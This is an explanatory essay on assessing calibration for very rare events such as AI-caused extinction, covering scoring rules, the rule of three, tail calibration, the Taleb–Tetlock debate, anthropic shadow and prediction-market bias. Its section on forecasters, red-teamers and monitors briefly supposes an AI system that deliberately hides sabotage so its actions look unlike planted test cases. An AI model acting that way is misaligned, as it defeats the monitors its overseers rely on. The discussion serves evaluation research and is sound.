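# How to assess the calibration of judgments about events almost never observed

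## What does it mean to be calibrated about an event that almost never happens?

A judge is well calibrated if about 2% of the events they give a 2% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability they state. Weather forecasters can check their calibration within a season or two, because rain is common and they learn the next day whether it fell. People who estimate the probability of catastrophes have no such track record, because these events have happened rarely or never. Researchers in statistics, forecasting and AI safety have therefore proposed substitutes for a track record, which differ considerably in what they can establish.

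A disagreement about extinction risk shows why anyone would want to assess calibration for events that almost never happen. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists in various global dangers and superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record on short-range forecasting questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants had four months and good incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group materially changed the other's view. How could anyone find out which group is better calibrated?

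Waiting until 2100 to score the forecasts is a poor solution, because governments and companies need to know long before then, and if extinction does come, nobody will be left to score them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for formal models of AI risk. People can validate a risk model only by checking it against outcomes, but they build such models to prevent those outcomes. An actuary can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes.

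### Calibration, discrimination and scores

The standard definition comes from psychology. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) calls a judge calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true statements among those the judge assigns a given probability equals that probability. To measure calibration, an experimenter collects many probabilities for statements whose truth is known or soon will be, groups them into bands (such as 60 to 69%), and compares the average probability in each band with the share of statements that were true.

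Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A judge can have this ability without being calibrated, and vice versa. Four hypothetical forecasters each judge the same 900 events, of which 18 happen. The base rate, which is how often this kind of event happens in a defined set of cases, is therefore 2%.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibrated? | Discrimination (0.5 = none, 1 = perfect) | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
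|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% for all 900 | 18 of 900 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| B | 10% for 100 events; 1% for the other 800 | 10 of 100; 8 of 800 | Yes | 0.73 | 0.0188 | 0.086 |
| C | 30% for the same 100; 5% for the other 800 | 10 of 100; 8 of 800 | No, far too high | 0.73 | 0.0247 | 0.121 |
| D | 0.1% for all 900 | 18 of 900 | No, far too low | 0.50 | 0.0200 | 0.139 |

The discrimination column shows the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. B and C have the same AUC because they rank the events identically, although C's percentages are three to five times too high.

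Forecaster A knows only the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that base-rate forecasts are calibrated by construction but often too vague to be very useful. They say forecasters should aim to make predictions as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated. Even A's method is unavailable for human extinction, because nobody has a set of comparable cases from which to estimate the base rate.

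The last two columns are scores, formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, so lower is better. If f is the forecast and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the Brier score is (f − o)². The logarithmic score is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), he was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

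A rule with that property is a proper scoring rule: stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes that the chance is q, and states f, expects a penalty of

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (f − q)² depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero when f = q. The logarithmic score is also proper. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, |f − o|, fails badly on rare events, though it looks just as reasonable and the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists it beside the other two. Someone who believes an event has a 2% chance expects a penalty of 0.0392 for saying 2%, but only 0.02 for saying 0%. Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating 0% for every event they believe is less than 50% likely.

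Proper scores combine calibration and discrimination in one number, but the two can be separated. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe the meteorologist Allan Murphy's method for splitting the Brier score into the uncertainty in the events themselves, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. For forecaster C the sum is 0.0196 + 0.0059 − 0.0008 = 0.0247. Forecaster B has the same credit and no miscalibration penalty. All of B's skill at picking out the dangerous cases therefore lowers the Brier score by only 0.0008, which illustrates how little such skill can change this score when events are rare.

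Forecaster D understates the risk twentyfold, but the Brier score worsens only from 0.0196 to 0.0200, while the logarithmic score worsens by about 40%. C has the worst Brier score, and D has the worst logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that such reversals are unavoidable. An ideal forecaster gets the best score under every proper rule in the long run, but different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The assessor therefore has to choose a rule that fits the decision at stake. Where understating a catastrophe is the more serious error, the logarithmic score seems the better fit.

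Averaging scores across rare and common events hides even more about a forecaster's skill on the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the common ones gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but is moderately good on the common ones gets a lower score, about 0.1, and looks clearly better. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

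The logarithmic score has its own weakness at very low probabilities. If a forecaster says 0% and the event happens, the penalty is infinite, so people who run forecasting systems sometimes cap it. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that capping the penalty at its value for a forecast of 0.001 makes the score improper. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1 in 2,000 gets the same capped penalty for stating 1 in 2,000 as for stating zero if the event happens, and a slightly smaller penalty for stating zero if it doesn't. The forecaster can therefore expect a better score by stating zero. Many estimates of the probability of catastrophe are low enough to have this problem.

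### One forecast and many

A single judgment is not enough to determine any of these measures. In the subjectivist view, a probability is a degree of belief, so there is no correct probability "out there" to compare with the stated one. If a judge gives a statement a 70% probability and it proves false, that doesn't show that the judge was mistaken. But Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) point out in the later version of *Calibration of probabilities* that a judge who gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements, only 25 of which are true, is clearly wrong.

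Scoring the tournament's one question would not help much either. If 2100 arrives without extinction by AI, the logarithmic penalty will be 0.004 for the superforecasters' median and 0.030 for the experts'. Somebody who had dismissed the whole idea and said 0% would beat both. (How many outcomes it takes to tell such forecasters apart is a matter of sample size.)

So a claim that the 3% is "well calibrated" has to be about a larger set of judgments that includes it, and somebody has to choose that set. The choice matters because a forecaster can be well calibrated over a large set and still be seriously wrong about a small part of it, and catastrophe forecasts are nearly always a small part. Suppose a forecaster gave 3% to 1,000 events, 20 of which concerned AI, and 30 of the 1,000 happened. That record looks perfect, but if events like those 20 happen 10% of the time, or 0.3% of the time,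 the expected total changes by less than two, which nobody would notice.

Lichtenstein and colleagues treat calibration as essentially a property of individuals. They warn that pooling answers across people can hide the differences between them, and can produce serious bias when many people answer only a few questions, since one or two deceptive items then worsen everyone's results. The 0.38% and the 3% are medians of groups. An assessor may treat a group's median as the output of a single judge, but a good result for the median would not show that any particular member is well calibrated. An assessor also cannot directly compare a superforecaster's record on elections with an AI expert's record on AI benchmarks. Gneiting and Raftery stress that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some things are easier to predict than others.

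### Forecasters, red-teamers and monitors

Three kinds of judge state probabilities about rare harms from AI, and each means something different by the number.

A forecaster, who may be a person or a language model, gives the probability that an event in the world will happen by some date, as in the tournament. Forecasters' calibration is hard to assess because the outcome comes late or never.

A red-teamer is a person or system that searches for failures in an AI model before others encounter them. The important estimate is the chance that failures remain after the search. For example, a red team might try 10,000 ways of getting past a model's safeguards, find none that works, and put the chance that one exists at 5%. If a user later gets past the safeguards, we know that a way existed, but even a year without a known case can't rule one out.

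A monitor, which may be a person or another AI model, watches an AI's behaviour and flags what looks harmful. For each action, such as a command or a file edit, it gives the probability that the action is harmful. A monitor makes far more judgments than any forecaster, perhaps millions, so the number of judgments is not a problem. But almost all of the actions are harmless, and someone has to establish independently which ones were not. Many monitors produce only a suspicion score, which is enough to measure discrimination, but calibration has no meaning until someone converts the scores to probabilities.

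### Substitute tests and their validity

The catastrophe whose probability is being judged is the target event. Assessors who cannot wait for it have six main substitutes:

- Pooling gathers forecasts of many different rare events into one set and compares the number that happened with the number the forecasts implied.
- Proxy events are commoner or nearer events that an assessor scores in place of the target event.
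- Seed questions come from the expert's own field, and the assessor knows the answers, or soon will, while the expert does not.
- A conditional tree is a set of linked forecasts, each of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", running from near-term indicators to the target event.
- Decomposition splits one probability into steps or causes, which the judge estimates separately and then recombines.
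- Coherence and agreement scores compare a judge's probabilities with each other or with other judges' probabilities, and require no outcomes.

These methods all measure accuracy on something other than the target event. Transfer is the extent to which that accuracy carries over to that event. Three questions about transfer apply to every method.

A good record on test questions may not show the skill needed to judge rare events. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within about two years, mostly in geopolitics and economics. Judging a danger 78 years off may draw on the same habits of mind, or it may depend on technical understanding that those questions never required. Similarly, a red-teamer who is excellent at finding failures may not be good at estimating how many are left.

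Practice at telling 40% from 60% does little to prepare people to tell 0.1% from 1%. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people gave ranges that they believed had only a 2% chance of missing the true value, and the ranges missed it 20 to 50% of the time. The way a question is asked can affect the answer even more than the judge's knowledge does. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the general public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds. An employee of the institute, commenting under its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this effect, but added that low-probability forecasting has had very little study. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024),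 *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

*Do the events have the same causes?* A meteorologist with a superb record on 2% chances of snow has shown skill at judging low probabilities, but that record carries no information about AI catastrophes, because they and snow have unrelated causes. Nearer events in the same field are more likely to share causes with a catastrophe. Some of the tournament's short-range questions concerned AI progress, which both groups underestimated, superforecasters more so. But faster progress is at most one cause of a catastrophe, and a person can predict it correctly while misjudging whether people will keep control of the resulting systems. Tests of monitors have a similar problem. Engineers can plant harmful actions in a test set and count how many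 the monitor catches, but an AI system that deliberately hides its sabotage may produce actions that look nothing like the planted ones.

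## How much could waiting for outcomes ever show?

Waiting for outcomes is the obvious way to settle a disagreement about risk, but for rare events it takes a very long time. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance each year, another gives it 1%, and the years pass quietly. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this favours the first forecaster. It is the probability of what happened if the first is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. Each quiet year multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A ratio of 20 would move someone from even odds to 95% confidence, and reaching it takes

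ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331 years

without the event. Even that assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which seems unlikely for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

A catastrophe would shift the evidence more than a quiet year does, but a single event still wouldn't establish which forecaster is right. In the first year it would favour the 1% forecaster by a factor of 10. In year 100 the factor would be only about 4, because the 99 quiet years before it would have favoured the other forecaster. In year 255 the event would leave the evidence for the two forecasters roughly equal.

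The extinction tournament offers much less evidence than this. If humanity has not gone extinct by 2100, that outcome will favor the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03. A person who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right would end up 50.7% confident in the lower one. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take 113 independent questions with the same two forecasts, all ending without the event.

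### The rule of three

A related calculation needs no second forecaster. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A hundred trials without an event rule out probabilities above about 3%, and ruling out anything above 0.1% takes 3,000.

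Drug safety researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for the effect and how long it followed the patients, since finding no cases means little if the search was careless. The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug labels using the rule can make unobserved side effects seem more common than they are. Similarly, 100 years without an event are compatible with an annual risk of 3%, but they give no reason to think the risk is that high.

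### Scores that favour "never"

Some events are rare but still frequent enough to score, and there the choice of score can hide whether a forecaster has any skill. The standard example is from 1884, when Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published three months of tornado predictions. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, give his totals:

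| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley predicted none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Had he predicted "no tornado" every time, he would have been right 98.2% of the time. That August, a correspondent wrote in *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%.

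Yet Finley did have skill. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of the cases, so 100 tornado predictions made at random would have caught about two, and his caught 28. The Peirce skill score, also from 1884, reflects this. It is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted minus the share of tornado-free cases in which the forecaster raised a false alarm. Finley gets 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52. The ignoramus gets zero, as does anyone who always predicts a tornado. Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only skill score in the literature adequate for rare and severe events.

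But a better score can't make up for a shortage of events. The 95% margin of error on Finley's hit rate of 55% is about 14 percentage points either way, and with five tornadoes instead of 51 it would be about 44 points. Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, notes that most measures of this kind shrink to trivial values as events become rarer, whatever the forecaster's skill. He proposes fitting a formula for the hit rate at base rate p, κp^(1/η − 1), to moderately rare events and then extrapolating to rarer ones. For a hypothetical system with κ = 1 and η = 0.75, the hit rate is 22% for events with a 1% base rate and 5% for events with a 0.01% base rate. This works for rainfall or wind speed, because moderate and extreme storms are points on the same scale. It is much less clear that the method could be applied to human extinction, which has no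 obvious moderate version.

Finley gave yes-or-no answers. Forecasters who state probabilities can use the Brier score, but it too is less informative when events are rare. Someone who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), and perfect foresight scores zero, so skill can lower the expected score on a question by at most b(1 − b). For a coin flip that is 0.25. For an event with a 0.1% base rate it is about 0.001, so a forecaster would need perfect foresight on about 250 such questions to match the reduction from one coin flip. This is why perfect skill on rare events lost to moderate skill on common ones in the example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

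Checking calibration alone can be worse still. The same paper gives the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% rather than 10%, and none of the other 95 does, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated despite being far more useful. The proper scores do favour the second forecaster, whose Brier score is 14% lower than the first's and whose logarithmic score is 43% lower.

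### Scoring only the disasters

People rarely ask how good a forecast was until after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and prosecutors tried six scientists and a government official for failing to warn the public. A court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter in 2012. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that it is a mistake to judge forecasts only on cases where disaster struck, because the best strategy is then always to predict disaster. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier penalty in every such case is (1 − f)², where f is the forecast probability of disaster, so the penalty is lowest when f is 100%.

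The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each outcome, and another knew only the overall average. An "extremist" added 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's predictions.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
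|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Knows only the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how this encourages forecasters to exaggerate. They get credit if the disaster happens, and they face no penalty as long as it hasn't, because nobody checks their forecasts.

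The remedy is for assessors to group cases by forecast rather than by outcome, for example by counting how many of the events given a 2% chance happened. Those who care most about extremes can also use weighted proper scoring rules, which emphasize extreme outcomes without discarding the other cases.

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, so a reputation system that rewards forecasters for their scores on such questions would push them to understate the risk.

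### Calibration in the tail

Many forecasters give a full probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and the assessor wants to know whether its upper end is right. Good calibration overall does not guarantee this. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define a separate property, tail calibration, which has two parts:

- Occurrence: outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply. Formally, the probability of exceeding the threshold, divided by the average probability the forecasts gave to exceeding it, approaches 1 as the threshold rises.
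- Severity: when outcomes do exceed the threshold, they exceed it by the amounts the forecasts imply. For example, a tenth of these outcomes should fall in the range that the forecasts marked as the worst tenth.

A forecaster can pass either part and fail the other, for instance by predicting the right number of floods but expecting all of them to be mild.

Proper scoring rules can't show whether a forecast has the right tail. According to a theorem that Allen and colleagues cite and extend, for any proper scoring rule there is a forecast with the wrong tail whose expected score is as close as you like to that of the true distribution. Using several scoring rules together doesn't help. When they compared two ways of statistically correcting a weather model's forecasts of European rainfall, the method with the better average score, by about 1%, was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain, while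 the other was well calibrated there.

Finding this out took 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations from 112 weather stations over two years. The highest threshold, 15 mm in a day, was at about the 99.5th percentile, which leaves roughly 400 cases above it. If we treat these cases as independent, even though neighbouring stations get rain from the same storms, the standard error on the occurrence ratio is about 5%. If only one observation in 10,000 exceeded the threshold, there would be about eight cases and a standard error of 35%, and we would have only those eight amounts for the severity part.

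The problem is hard even when data are available. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found that state-of-the-art models of British wind speeds were not tail calibrated. Training them to do better on extreme winds made them less well calibrated overall.

### Taleb and Tetlock on yes-or-no forecasts

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research programme identified the superforecasters, have had a long argument centred on the severity part of tail calibration. Taleb argues that we can learn almost nothing about the harms that matter most from a record on yes-or-no questions, because those harms are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total.

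Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the mathematics. Let p be the probability that a harm exceeds some threshold K, such as a number of deaths. It is tempting to treat K × p as the expected harm from such events. When tails are thin this is nearly right for high thresholds, since most events that pass the threshold only just pass it. In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding K falls only as fast as K^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail, and the true expected harm is larger by a factor of

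α / (α − 1).

The factor is 2 when α is 2, and 7.7 when α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses for illustration. When α is 1 or less, the expected harm is infinite, at least in theory. A forecaster could thus be perfectly calibrated about whether a threshold will be crossed and still not tell us how much harm to expect. Taleb also objects to questions about whether there will be a "collapse" or a "disaster", because fat-tailed harms have no typical size.

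Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, applied this to COVID-19. They put α for pandemic deaths below 1 and concluded that nobody should forecast those deaths as a single number. More data would hardly help, because for one common fat-tailed distribution it takes about 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as well as 30 observations do for a bell curve. They recommended taking precautions early and studying the shape of the tail with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They also called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tail risks a "masquerade".

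In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments were never meant to assess tail risks. US intelligence agencies sponsored them to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organizers chose events they thought had a 10 to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores were 25 to 70% lower than its competitors'.

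Tetlock and colleagues' more interesting argument is that precaution needs probabilities too. People can tell frightening stories about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, and society can't act on all of them. Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, but separating those from the serious ones requires judging how likely each one is. Tetlock and colleagues think it is better to make that judgment openly and try to improve it. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic the next year was 10% rather than 1%.

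They also concede that the benefits of their methods may fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows where this happens because nobody had tested the methods on tail risks. In a footnote, they grant that we "may have to wait centuries" to learn who is well calibrated about such events, which roughly matches the 331-year calculation.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) denied that the two approaches complement each other and added a new argument. With a fat tail, a small error in the probability corresponds to a large error in the size of the event. If the tail exponent α is 0.5, halving the probability of exceedance means quadrupling the threshold, so a forecaster whose probability is off by a factor of two has in effect confused a disaster with one four times as large. They also asked for evidence that better probabilities help anyone,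 and doubted that revising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision.

Taleb's objection seems right for most of the harms that people call catastrophes. "Will an AI-enabled attack kill more than 1,000 people?" puts an attack that kills 1,001 people together with one that kills 100 million, and a calibrated answer doesn't distinguish them. But the objection is weakest for extinction. By Taleb's derivation, the shortcut K × p is exact when every event beyond the threshold does the same harm, and extinction nearly meets that condition because nobody is left to kill. Whether humanity goes extinct by 2100 is a genuine yes-or-no question, and its probability is worth knowing. The obstacle is that, as Tetlock's side concedes, a record on events with a 10 to 90% chance is no evidence of skill at 0.38% or 3%.

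### Records kept by survivors

Some catastrophes can't appear in any record, because they would have killed the people who kept it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical frequencies therefore lead people to systematically underestimate the danger of events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. However common these events are, survivors will always look back on a history in which none destroyed them. Tegmark and Bostrom made a similar argument in *Nature* in 2005. They wrote that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long can't rule out that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilized every 1,000 years.

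Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is wrong, because it uses only half of the evidence. A simple model shows why. Suppose that supervolcanoes erupt at an average rate of λ per million years, that each eruption has a 10% chance of ending all life, and that survivors count N eruptions over the past million years. The probability of N eruptions, all of them survived, is

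(e^(−λ) λᴺ / N!) × 0.9ᴺ.

The last factor accounts for the chance of surviving, and it doesn't depend on λ. The rate that best fits the evidence is therefore N, just as it would be if eruptions were harmless.

The argument for a shadow takes survival as given and uses only the number of eruptions survivors should expect to see. That number is 0.9λ, because histories with many eruptions tend to leave no survivors. On that reasoning, nine observed eruptions suggest a true rate of ten. Thomas accepts this step but points out that survival is also evidence. Its probability is e^(−0.1λ), which is higher when the rate is low, so including it brings the estimate from ten back to nine.

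In Rose's (2024) forum thread about Thomas's paper, some commenters argued that an anthropic shadow might remain if observers reason as though they were drawn at random from a narrow group, such as everyone living at the same stage of a young civilization. But they agreed that nobody seems to have defended that choice of group.

The effect may be small even on assumptions more favourable to the shadow. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a constant annual extinction rate μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the annual risk were above about 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. They consider such risks almost ruled out, and risks above 1 in 87,000 unlikely. (The rule of three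 gives a bound between the two, 1 in 67,000.) They then allow for the possibility that humans needed a long time to become able to study their own past. If that ability arrives by chance in a single step, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is on average. That is because the few species that became observers despite very high extinction rates would have done so unusually fast, and would see a short history behind them. The bound breaks down only if the ability takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, with almost no chance of arriving early, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

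These bounds cover only natural dangers that our ancestors also faced. The record for newer dangers is far too short. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which rules out annual extinction risks from them above about 3.6%. If we count from ChatGPT's release four years ago, the same calculation rules out only annual extinction risks from AI above 53%. The AI systems that worry people most may not exist yet.

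## Can many rare-event forecasts be pooled into one test?

A forecaster can give probabilities for hundreds of different rare events, and an assessor can count how many happen, without waiting centuries for one kind of catastrophe. If the probabilities are right, their sum is the expected number of events.

### The expected-count test

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events. The probabilities add up to 5, so about five events should happen. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2. The probability that none happens is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so an assessor who saw none would have good reason to think the forecasts were too high.

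Forecasts with different probabilities can be pooled, such as a 0.5% chance of a coup and a 4% chance of a bank failure. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected count of events is Σpᵢ, and if the events are independent, the variance of the count is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The test is less sensitive than the example suggests. With 500 forecasts of 1%, anywhere from 1 to 10 events is compatible with good calibration at the usual 95% level. If the true chance of each event were 0.1%, at least one would still happen 39% of the time, and the assessor would then miss a tenfold overestimate. If the true chance were 2%, the count would reach 11 only about 42% of the time, so the assessor would usually miss a twofold underestimate. Errors in different parts of the pool can also cancel out, like those on the 20 AI questions among 1,000 others.

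### More people or more questions?

Adding people to the pool does not add outcomes, as adding questions would. If 100 experts each give the same catastrophe a 3% chance, their probabilities add up to 3, but there is still only one outcome to check them against. A larger panel therefore measures expert opinion more precisely but provides no further evidence about whether the experts are right.

Adding questions helps less than it seems to if the questions share causes. Ten questions about bank failures in ten countries may all depend on whether there is a global financial crisis. Statisticians allow for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

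n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of questions, m is the number in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If the 500 questions fall into 50 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 500/2.8, or about 179. The expected count is still 5, because dependence never changes it. But the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 3.7, which makes a count of zero much less surprising.

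If all ten questions in a group always had the same outcome, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 50. The chance of seeing no events would then be 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, rather than 0.7%. The formula also covers the 100 experts: they form one group of 100 with a correlation of 1, so their effective sample size is one. (Seed questions that depend on one another need the same correction.)

### Unlikely outcomes on prediction markets

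The largest pools of forecasts come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Journalists often report a price of 5 cents as a 5% probability. Researchers can test that interpretation by checking how often 5-cent contracts pay out.

In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) pooled 313,972 prices from Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange. The prices run from 2021 to April 2025 and were all taken from the last ten days before a market closed. The pool is smaller than that number suggests, because the prices come from 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, and half the prices are mirror images of the other half. Someone who buys Yes at 5 cents is trading with someone who buys No at 95.

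People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias and have known about it at racetracks since the 1940s. The errors are small in percentage points. A straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the Yes prices implies that events priced at 5 cents happened about 3.4% of the time.

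The evidence from Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain, is much less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed 588 million trades there in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026). Buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents for contracts priced below 10 cents, and about 0.94% of those contracts paid out. Buyers therefore lost 19% of the money they spent, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%.

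The result also depends on whether each contract or each event counts as one question. An election with ten candidates has ten contracts, one per candidate. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted all contracts equally, cheap contracts lost 6.3%. When they weighted events equally instead, cheap contracts gained 4.1%, because events with many contracts tended to have worse returns. Anyone who runs an expected-count test has to make the same choice.

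None of this covers probabilities as low as those in dispute over extinction. Kalshi's prices are whole cents from 1 to 99, so no trader can express a probability of 0.38%. If an event has a 0.1% chance, its contract price will be at least ten times too high even if every trader knows the true figure.

### Differences by subject and time

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject and the time left before a market closes. Le converted each price p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitted a line:

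log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so unlikely outcomes are too expensive. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme and unlikely outcomes are too cheap.

The table shows the probability that a 10-cent price would imply under some of Le's Kalshi slopes. It sets *a* to zero to show the effect of the slope alone, so these probabilities are illustrations rather than corrected forecasts.

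| Subject | Last hour | 2 days to 1 week before | Over 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 5.0% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sports | 8.2% | 9.2% | 2.1% |
| Crypto | 10.2% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Finance | 10.8% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Weather | 18.0% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Entertainment | 14.4% | 8.7% | 10.8% |

The same price can therefore correspond to anything from 1.8% to 18%. Unlikely outcomes are generally more overpriced at long horizons, but they are underpriced in the last hour of weather markets. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, likewise found that temperature longshots were overpriced mainly when the day was still far off.

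Political prices on Kalshi have the worst calibration of any subject but the best discrimination, meaning they best separate events that happen from events that don't. They also have the lowest Brier score, so an assessor who looked only at that score would conclude that they were the most trustworthy probabilities on the exchange.

The studies disagree about the bias in some subjects. Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias in politics than in most other subjects, perhaps because they counted each contract once a day, whereas Le's slopes give more weight to large trades. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.74 for trades of over 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the bias in politics and crypto but not in sports. Yet *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, reports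 it in every subject, with an overall slope of 1.112. At that slope, a 10-cent price implies a probability of about 8%.

When Le allowed for dependence between trades on the same event, the standard errors became about 50 times as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so roughly 2,500 trades carried as much information as one independent observation. In the thesis, the same kind of correction made the results for two time horizons statistically insignificant.

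Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95, where a one-cent step changes the log-odds a lot, so these slopes have not been tested on the rarest events.

### Fees, locked-up money and beliefs

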